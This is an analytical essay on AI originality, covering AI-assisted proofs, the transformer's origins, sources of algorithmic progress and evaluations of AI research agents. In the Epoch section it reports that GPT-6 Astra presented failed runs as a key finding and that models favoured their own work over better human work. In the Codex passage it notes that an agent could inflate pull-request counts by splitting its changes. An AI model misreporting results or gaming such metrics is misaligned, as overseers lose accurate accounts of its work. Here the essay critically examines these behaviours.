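The proof is correct, since several independent programs have checked all 17 million lines of its Lean version. Specialists are still working out which of its ideas are new. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with AI help, explains how the hypothesis follows from the bound, but reduces the bound to 13 statements whose proofs it leaves to the Lean version. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that also leaves out the central arithmetic estimate. Mathematicians can therefore follow the more familiar part of the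 proof, but they understand least the part most likely to contain a new idea. Pagel expects it to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, and perhaps new techniques.

Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields and measured how widely each proof ranged. The comparison included three theorems proved by people, among them Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof had the widest range, equivalent to an even spread over 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields.

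This is suggestive, but Zador is not a mathematician and warns that the map came from automatic analysis of text and code. The method assigned whole files to fields, partly by file name. A Lean proof must include any background the library lacks, so the measure may partly reflect how much groundwork a proof needed.

### Four thousand attempts

OpenAI's October release allows a rough estimate of how often AI systems fail, which famous successes don't show. OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, or 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

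Leech and colleagues caution that only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI published prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the rest received. An earlier announcement implied a success rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen.

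Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. But the proof about zeros above 7/8 did not come from the standard procedure and presumably cost much more.

Some of the proofs combined earlier methods or results. The paper on zeros above 7/8 describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Another paper settles whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, and a natural plan was to define the whole numbers within the fractions in a way that would extend that result. The model's proof avoids this step and relies on two other theorems from the same release,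 which AI had also only just produced.

### Whether models mainly find counterexamples

Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (12 August 2026) that for almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved, the solution was a counterexample. A counterexample can be a single strange object and doesn't have to cover every case as a proof does, so one might suspect that models succeed by trying a very large number of constructions.

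Gowers was cautious about this idea, partly because it is hard to define a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that for every number there is a larger odd number that isn't such a sum, but nobody would call it a counterexample, because the hard part was to prove something about every large odd number. Gowers suggested looking at which object in a statement requires the real work.

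Later results went against the counterexample theory. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release (21%) are counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis and the local smoothing conjecture were both proved. Counterexamples may still be overrepresented among the famous successes, perhaps because mathematicians spend less effort looking for exceptions to claims they believe.

Gowers also argued that models could not yet be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because with their speed they would then have produced far more results. Eight weeks later OpenAI released 722 papers in one day. That weakens his argument considerably, but his conclusion may still be right, since a system could produce many proofs and still be poor at choosing questions.

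### Bridges and mountains

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, distinguished two ways AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. One is by connecting different fields. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, he says that language models have deep knowledge of many fields and should be good at finding connections between them. His example is a chance conversation in which the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised a formula that the number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found while studying the zeros of the zeta function, because the same formula appears in the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei. A model with knowledge of both subjects could make that connection without the conversation.

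The alternative was that the proof would require developing a whole new theory, which Sanderson compares to building a mountain. Mathematicians had to develop the theories of elliptic curves and modular forms over a long time before anyone could prove Fermat's Last Theorem by connecting them. Sanderson thought an AI able to build the right new theory would have a quite different kind of intelligence from the kind current models show.

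From what is known so far, the Riemann proof fits the bridge description better. Its main tools already existed, and Alpöge describes the plan as a combination. But combining existing tools can require a lot of new work. The theory of theta lifts didn't include the idea of chaining √X of them together, and if such chains prove useful elsewhere, mathematicians may later regard them as the start of a new subject.

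Zador recounts that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. In October, Tao said on a podcast that the hypothesis was beyond the reach of current AI, and that people and AI working together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, decades earlier than he had suggested, but he may turn out to be right about the new connection.

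Zador also counts Tao among the mathematicians who say that AI proofs draw on more areas than human proofs do. This describes the unit distance and Riemann proofs well, but it fits the non-sofic group result less well, because there the model went deeper into a specialised theory than most specialists had thought worthwhile. Models can evidently do more than make superficial connections between distant subjects.

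### Who chooses the question

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks proof is the wrong test of AI's limits. He points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that machines took over numerical calculation and then much of algebraic manipulation without ending mathematics. They are now taking over proof, which leaves asking the right questions and opening new fields. In August 2026, Ord found "very little evidence" that AI systems could do either.

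Ord argues that finding good mathematical questions requires homing in on them without generating most of the bad ones. Being able to judge whether a given question is interesting isn't enough, because there are too many to judge. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that took a microsecond to prove each true statement would still not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out.

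The argument works against blind enumeration, but a language model's training makes it much more likely to produce statements like those mathematicians have thought worth writing down. Ord allows that such training might also teach a model to ask good questions, but doubts it, because there is no good benchmark for questions and therefore no good reward for reinforcement learning. Imitation might also favour questions that resemble old ones.

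Results since August have done little to contradict Ord. People posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 and the Navier–Stokes prize problem in 2000, and the October release also consisted of attempts at problems people had already posed. Claude's August paper is a small exception, because its theorem was not the one Sumner had asked for. The best evidence of good questions from AI is inside the proofs. Two examples are whether number fields could supply many unit distances and how long a chain of theta lifts needs to be. In each case, though, the larger problem supplied the reason for the question and a way to tell whether the answer helped.

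Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. Ord doesn't rule this out and thinks AI may acquire the missing abilities very quickly. They disagree mostly about whether success at proof is already evidence of those abilities. The evidence so far can't settle this, because almost nobody has reported a serious test in which a model had to choose its own problems.

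### What successes can show, and how long concepts take

The solved problems show that AI systems can combine known ideas to reach results that leading experts had sought for decades. This refutes the strictest version of the imitation ceiling for mathematics, though Alpöge's role means that the Riemann proof is evidence about a person and a model working together. The solved problems don't show that recombination can solve most open problems. OpenAI reported no progress on about 91% of the problems in October, and the release gives no reason. Some may need a new concept, while others may only need more computing time.

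Another worry is that AI solved the famous problems that happened to suit it, and people then took them as typical. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, who notes that people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035, though some of those forecasts may have been out of date.

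Famous open problems are a useful test because, according to *Math after AI* (2026), solving one is the easiest way to verify that a person has done something both novel and interesting. But the solution may be a narrow trick or a technique with many other uses, and a proof checker can't distinguish the two. There is no such test for new concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls adding a theorem, a personal best, to his slides for a talk at the last minute because the proof seemed so obvious and the result so striking. In such cases, most of the work went into the ideas that made the theorem easy, and a count of solved problems mostly leaves out that work.

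Sanderson's account of group theory shows how slow recognition can be. Formulas for equations of degree two, three and four had existed since the sixteenth century, but nobody could find one for degree five. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the answer was related to symmetry. Rearranging the letters in (a + b)(c + d) in every possible way gives only three different values, which lets one reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To extend the method to degree five, Lagrange would have needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, and there isn't one.

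Lagrange solved nothing with this idea, and most mathematicians then cared more about applications to physics. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is no general formula for degree five. Évariste Galois then turned the question about symmetry into the beginnings of group theory. The French Academy rejected his work, which was incomplete and hard to follow, and the idea took roughly a century to settle into a form that mathematicians agreed was valuable. Its uses in particle physics and cryptography came later still. Training a model in 1831 to produce whatever the Academy would accept would have discouraged group theory.

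## How much past progress in AI came from combining known parts

New methods in AI usually gain acceptance faster than group theory did. The transformer appeared in June 2017 and displaced its main rivals within a few years. Earlier papers had described nearly all of its parts, so we can check how much of this breakthrough was already known to specialists.

### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. Most of the best systems at the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Such a network can't process the 100th word until it has processed the first 99, so it makes poor use of chips that can do many calculations at once. Information from the first word can also be lost over the next 99 updates to the summary.

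A transformer lets every word draw directly on every other word. In "The cook dropped the plate because it was hot", the meaning of "it" depends mostly on "plate". The model turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query for "it" matches each word's key, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In a well-trained model, "plate" gets a large weight. This calculation is called attention, or self-attention when the words belong to the same text.

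*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added attention to a recurrent network. Earlier networks had to encode a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it. With attention, the network could use different source words for each word it wrote. The network's BLEU score, which measures how closely translations match human ones on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 17.8 to 26.8.

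Residual connections came from image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers could make a network worse. An 18-layer network misclassified 27.9% of images, and a 34-layer network misclassified 28.5%. They then added the input of each small block of layers to its output, so that the block only had to learn a correction. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

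Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a layer on a similar scale. In *Layer Normalization* (2016), Ba, Kiros and Hinton derived it from batch normalisation, which adjusts each neuron by comparing its inputs across many training examples. Layer normalisation instead compares many neurons on a single example, which makes it easy to use in recurrent networks.

Attention alone ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Position encoding fixes this by adding numbers that depend on a word's place in the sentence. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) used a learned version a month before the transformer appeared. The remaining part, the feed-forward layer, processes each word separately and is one of the oldest kinds of neural network.

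Even doing without a recurrent network had a precedent. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) used only attention and feed-forward layers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the paper, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in the project that produced the transformer.

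So the main novelty of the 2017 paper was a subtraction. To the knowledge of Vaswani and colleagues, no earlier system for turning one sequence into another had relied entirely on self-attention. They also made two useful additions:

- Multi-head attention runs several smaller attention calculations side by side. Using one head instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9.
- Scaling divides each match score by the square root of the length of the lists. With lists of 64 random numbers, scores typically vary by about 8. A word that scored 8 points higher than another would get about 3,000 times its weight, and training would have trouble changing that. Dividing by 8 reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

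The smaller of the two main models in "Attention Is All You Need" scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 25.2 for the best convolutional model, and needed about a third of the computing to train. Specialists already knew almost every part of it, but nobody had shown that these parts were enough without a recurrent network.

### Whether someone could have invented it in 2015

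Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas has a half-finished blog post explaining how one could have invented the transformer two years earlier. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, March 2015) is the best evidence that this was possible. It describes a model with several layers of attention, separate vectors for matching and for output, a position encoding, and a connection that added each layer's input to its output. The model predicted text about as well as recurrent networks did.

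That model lacked an important step found in the transformer, which gives every word its own query and updates every word's representation at each layer. It had a single query that gathered information from the stored words, and only that query changed from layer to layer. Layer normalisation didn't exist until July 2016, so in mid-2015 anyone building the published transformer design would have had to invent that too, or find a substitute.

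Slow chips probably did not prevent an earlier transformer. The smaller model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in 12 hours on eight P100 processors. By the paper's speed estimates, eight of the older K40s would have taken about 31 hours. A rough transformer therefore seems feasible in 2015, though the complete set of parts had been available for only 11 months when the actual transformer was published.

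The right parts are much easier to pick out once we know the answer. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) compared attention to all source words with attention to only a few at a time. The second kind gave large gains, and a sensible researcher might have pursued it instead. Other researchers were trying to replace recurrent networks with convolutions, which combine neighbouring words. Six months after the transformer appeared, *CNN Is All You Need* (2017) still proposed a convolutional alternative.

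In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, the writer Gwern builds up to the transformer step by step from simple counts of word sequences. Gwern calls this an "imaginary history" for teaching and says the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. The route passes through MLP-Mixer, an architecture from 2021, four years after the transformer. Gwern also describes the step to self-attention as the trickiest and not obvious, which weakens the claim that the rest of the field simply overlooked it.

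An automated researcher could, however, do a lot of trial and error. Suppose someone in 2016 had listed four options for each of six design choices, which makes 4,096 combinations. If each test took 12 hours, 100 machines could have tried them all in about three weeks. The hard part would have been thinking to include "no recurrent network" as an option.

### Reasoning models and the readiness of the parts

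Reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o scores 127 on capability and the reasoning model o3 scores 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Language models, reinforcement learning and automatic checking of answers had all existed for years, so the broad combination was not new. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the combination began to work partly because base models had become good enough to earn some reward. This fits Qu's finding that models learned nothing when they never produced a complete solution.

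Inventing reasoning models two years earlier might not have helped if the base models of the time were too weak. A researcher who tried the same combination on a weak base model could have correctly reported that it failed. Combinations therefore need retesting as their parts improve. People seldom have time to do this, but automated researchers might do it routinely. But we can't list the parts of o3 as we can for the transformer, because OpenAI has not published its full training method.

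Both advances also proved useful far beyond their original tasks. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out that researchers built the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. A search for better scores on a narrow task can therefore find a general method, but is not guaranteed to.

### Better data or better models

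Individual breakthroughs may give a misleading picture of progress if most gains come from less famous work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public dataset and one public model recipe, including the architecture and training settings, for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of these datasets and recipes, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

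At Patel and Han's largest training budget, 10^19 arithmetic operations, using the 2025 data instead of the 2019 data cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. The 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed amount for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores.

In terms of computing, though, the gains seem to overlap a lot. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, but Patel and Han estimate that the two together give 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is only slightly more than the gain from data alone.

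The data improved mostly through better selection. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets started from far more of the web, and some used a trained classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. This was also recombination, because classifiers, web archives and test runs were all familiar. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trying them.

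The result may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, an effect their small runs can't measure. They tuned few settings and didn't test synthetic data. Most of their datasets are selections from the same web archive, so gains from further selection could shrink.

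### A few changes that grow with scale

Patel and Han's comparison leaves out the transformer's own contribution, because their oldest model, GPT-2, was already a transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) includes that contribution. It tries to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

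Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced components of a small transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the tested improvements, including the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

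They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, which breaks down as follows. Because gains multiply, the shares use a logarithmic scale.

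| Change | Reduction in computing needed | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The largest gain therefore came from an architecture made mostly of known parts. The second largest came from correcting a mistake, which took careful measurement rather than a new combination. In 2020, researchers recommended spending most extra computing on larger models, partly because they had misjudged the trend from small ones. In 2022, others found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model.

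The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so small errors in the trend become large when it is extrapolated to the scale of 2023. The transformer and the better balance still account for most of the explained gain if the difference in trends is 25% larger or smaller. But LSTMs might have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small changes could explain the gap. Ho and colleagues found little sign of such scale effects in their statistical analysis of published models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions can change some estimates of this kind by nearly a factor of ten.

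Gundlach and colleagues argue that some apparent progress in algorithms comes from growth in computing. If a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with a larger computing budget, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, although nobody has invented anything. In their example, the measured gain rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

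Important combinations are also harder to find because a change that barely helps a small model, or even makes it worse, might be very valuable in a large one. An automated researcher that ran thousands of small experiments could discard an advance as important as the transformer unless it also measured how each change's effect varied with model size.

### Ideas that nobody has published

The next major advance might need an idea that is not in any paper, but the transformer's history suggests that new parts often begin as adaptations of old ones. Older translation systems matched the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, which is called alignment. Attention is a neural version of alignment. Bahdanau and colleagues turned the matches into weights that ordinary training could adjust. If future ideas differ from existing ones by about this much, a system that can adapt methods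 and test the results could plausibly find them.

But this history is based on successes that paid off quickly. For decades, few researchers worked on neural networks, other methods often worked better, and it took advances in data and computing to show what neural networks could do. Researchers looking for the next paradigm may likewise have to persist for years with an approach that performs worse than current models. Two large changes between 2012 and 2023 are also far too few to show how often progress will need something more original than the transformer.

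The record is least complete for the most recent work, because companies keep many of their methods secret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well its base models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. Since early 2026 the loss, a measure of prediction error, has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. The studies of past gains end before this acceleration, and we can't tell from the loss figures alone how much of it came from new ideas, better data or more computing.

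## How well AI systems do AI research today

Studies of AI systems doing research can be more specific than loss figures because they can examine each stage separately. An AI system could be excellent at running experiments and still depend on people to choose problems and come up with ideas.

### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI ideas for research on language models. The team paid 49 researchers to write one idea each on one of seven set topics, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which came from AI. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

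The human writers probably weren't at their best. Thirty-seven of them thought up their idea specifically for the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea only in about the top 43% of their past ideas. So the AI system beat ideas that good researchers produce at short notice for a fee, which may be much worse than ideas they would spend a year on.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. Each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing whose idea it was. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

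Models have improved so much since 2024 that these scores no longer describe current systems. But the drop is still a good reason to distrust any study that rates ideas without carrying them out, including Sternlicht and Hope's, because reviewers are much worse at seeing that a proposal won't work than at seeing that it is unusual.

The 2024 study also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 short ideas the system generated for each topic, or 5%, were distinct. If thousands of copies of an AI researcher explored in parallel but drew from the same 200 ideas, they would mostly produce duplicates, unless each copy started with different information or learned what the others had already tried.

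A system's ideas can differ from one another and still be copied from published work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one. Reviewers in an ordinary study don't search this hard, so they may rate an idea as original when it comes from a paper they haven't read.

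All three studies measure whether an AI system can think of an approach to a topic, and the follow-up also measures whether the approach works. Because the studies supplied the topic, they don't measure whether the system can tell which topics are worth researching.

### Papers with no human author

Other researchers have built systems that do everything from the idea to the finished paper. The Japanese company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist in 2024. It proposed ideas within a research area that people had set up, edited code, ran experiments and wrote papers for less than $15 each. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and it labeled some well-known methods novel.

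A second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), needed less preparation by people. Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

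The workshop was easier to get into than the main conference. Sakana says workshops typically accept 60% to 70% of submissions and main conferences 20% to 30%, and it judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. People had also picked the three from a larger number of papers the system wrote. One success in three is below the typical workshop acceptance rate, although three papers are far too few to estimate the system's own rate.

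The accepted paper reported a negative result. The system had tried a training penalty meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and the penalty didn't help. Well-documented failures can deserve publication, and this workshop specialised in them. But peer review of such a paper tests whether the work is competent and clearly described. Acceptance is weak evidence that the system can find a method other researchers would adopt. Sakana also chose the venue and publicised the outcome, and it had an obvious interest in presenting acceptance as a milestone.

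### Agents that improve early and then stall

Comparing AI agents with human experts on the same open problem avoids the inconsistency of peer review. Roberta Raileanu, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on open-ended discovery, described such comparisons in a 2026 talk. According to *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a write-up in Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, the best agents can already slightly improve the state of the art on problems such as speeding up a GPU routine. Their results improve quickly at first and then level off, while human experts given more time keep improving. Raileanu attributes this to agents being good at varying and combining known methods but weak at exploring unfamiliar paths.

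The account gives no scores, but *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a well-known benchmark from METR, found the same pattern. It set seven problems in AI research engineering, which more than 60 experts worked on in eight-hour attempts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents did best when they started afresh every half hour or two hours and kept the best result, which suggests that they gained little by building on their earlier work.

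Those agents ran on models from 2024, and current models can work productively for much longer. So RE-Bench is evidence that a plateau can occur, but not of where it occurs today. MLGym, a set of AI research tasks that Raileanu's team published in 2025, bears more directly on originality. Agents beat the starting solutions, but Air Street Press reports that they did so only by adjusting training settings and swapping architectures, never by inventing a method that a human expert would adopt.

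An agent that plateaus may not have run out of ideas. It might lose track of earlier results, repeat itself, or keep polishing its first approach when it should drop it. Better memory could then help, as could software that keeps a varied set of attempts, roughly as AlphaEvolve's store of programs does, even if the agent became no better at making conceptual leaps.

Raileanu puts most of the blame on what agents are rewarded for. Scaling up the abacus would not have produced a personal computer in the 1800s. One of the parts needed was the vacuum tube, which engineers developed to amplify radio signals, so an agent that keeps only what raises its score would have discarded it. Raileanu therefore proposes rewarding novelty, variety and interest as well as performance, but concedes that nobody has a good measure of the first three. As a stopgap, a language model can judge what people would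 find interesting.

A language model that judges how interesting ideas are has learned from what people found interesting before, so it might well undervalue the strangest useful ideas. Still, it could preserve an idea long enough for it to be combined with another. Raileanu's team has also built DiscoBench, which can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks. Agents trained on more of these tasks, and on more varied ones, did better on problems they hadn't seen. If this continues to hold, some of the plateau reflects a lack of practice at research rather than a fixed limit of language models. Raileanu's team works on these remedies, so she has a stake in the talk's claims that the plateau is serious and that it is curable.

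### Eighty-two per cent of the standard, and no finished tasks

The most informative recent test of research work outside the large laboratories comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

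The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists. In November, their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82% and 65% respectively. However, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard. The two successors are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters for this kind of work.

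A model that scores 82% on a task can still be far from finishing it. If a task has 20 items and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 in only about one attempt in 50. At 97% per item, it would succeed about half the time. Real items aren't independent and some matter more than others, but this is roughly why a model can do most of a job well and still hand in nothing that Epoch would accept unchanged. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that the items a model meets may be the easier ones.

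Research design is the area most relevant to ideas. In the October round, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run and learn from. Si and colleagues found much the same gap between ideas as proposed and ideas as carried out, in models two years older.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set too low a limit on how much text they could work with, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when a careful researcher would have raised the limit and run the test again. Knowing the literature does not prevent this kind of misinterpretation, and an automated laboratory that made it often would fill its records with false discoveries.

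The models showed similar weaknesses in the November round. They tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts, and fail to recognize their most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be particularly harmful in a system that judges its own research, because it would be less likely to try again. It also fits Boden's prediction that evaluating ideas would be harder for AI than generating them.

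The models did well on better-defined work. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre in November. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The results are a limited measure of AI research. Epoch's staff mostly analyse AI instead of building it, and some tasks, such as graphic design, depend on house style. The graders were judging work that might replace their own, which could make them strict, but Epoch also gets attention when models improve, which could make them lenient. A single attempt without feedback is also a harsh test, since employees often need a second draft too.

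A model can also save researchers time without finishing any tasks alone. If a report takes ten hours to write, and a researcher can check and repair a model's draft in two, the researcher works five times as fast. Companies can also use unreleased models and much more computing power on each problem than Epoch can. For these reasons, measurements inside companies can differ greatly from Epoch's without contradicting them.

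### What companies count

The simplest internal company figures measure how much staff use AI. In October 2025, OpenAI stated in *Codex is now generally available* that nearly all its engineers were using Codex, its coding agent, and that they were merging 70% more pull requests each week. Merging a pull request means accepting a proposed change to shared code. The 70% figure measures execution imprecisely, since an agent can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller changes. OpenAI published it in an announcement promoting Codex to other companies.

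Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. The company released this figure in September 2026, alongside three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development, according to Campbell (2026). "Leads" suggests more than writing code on request, and if Claude really directs a quarter of the work, its role goes well beyond what people usually expect of an assistant.

Claude's share of research depends on whether one counts projects or working time. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects, each taking one day, while people lead the other 74, each taking five days. Claude then leads 26% of the projects but under 7% of the working time. The projects people lead may also be the ones that determine what everyone else works on. An agent can lead a project by planning and running it after a person has decided that it is worth doing, so the 26% is better evidence of a large role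 in execution than of a role in choosing problems. The figure is also Anthropic's estimate about its own product.

Companies also survey their staff about how much AI helps. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. More generally, people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR had found in earlier research.

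In a 2025 METR trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Current tools are far better than those of early 2025, so the trial doesn't show whether AI slows developers down today. But developers may well still misjudge how AI affects their speed, because people who use AI for a task rarely learn how long it would have taken without it.

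### METR's measurement of Anthropic

Measuring how fast the resulting models improve avoids this problem. METR did this in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic and estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

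METR is less certain overall than that interval implies. It would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Models are also approaching the highest possible scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

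The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't examine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that its pace was otherwise unchanged. The scores of unreleased models, which Anthropic supplied, rule out that reading.

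METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It more tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this. The 80% applies only to the increase in the rate of progress. If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI assistance the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the true current rate is 1.4 times the old one, AI accounts for only about 0.3.

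Both organisations had interests in the outcome. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

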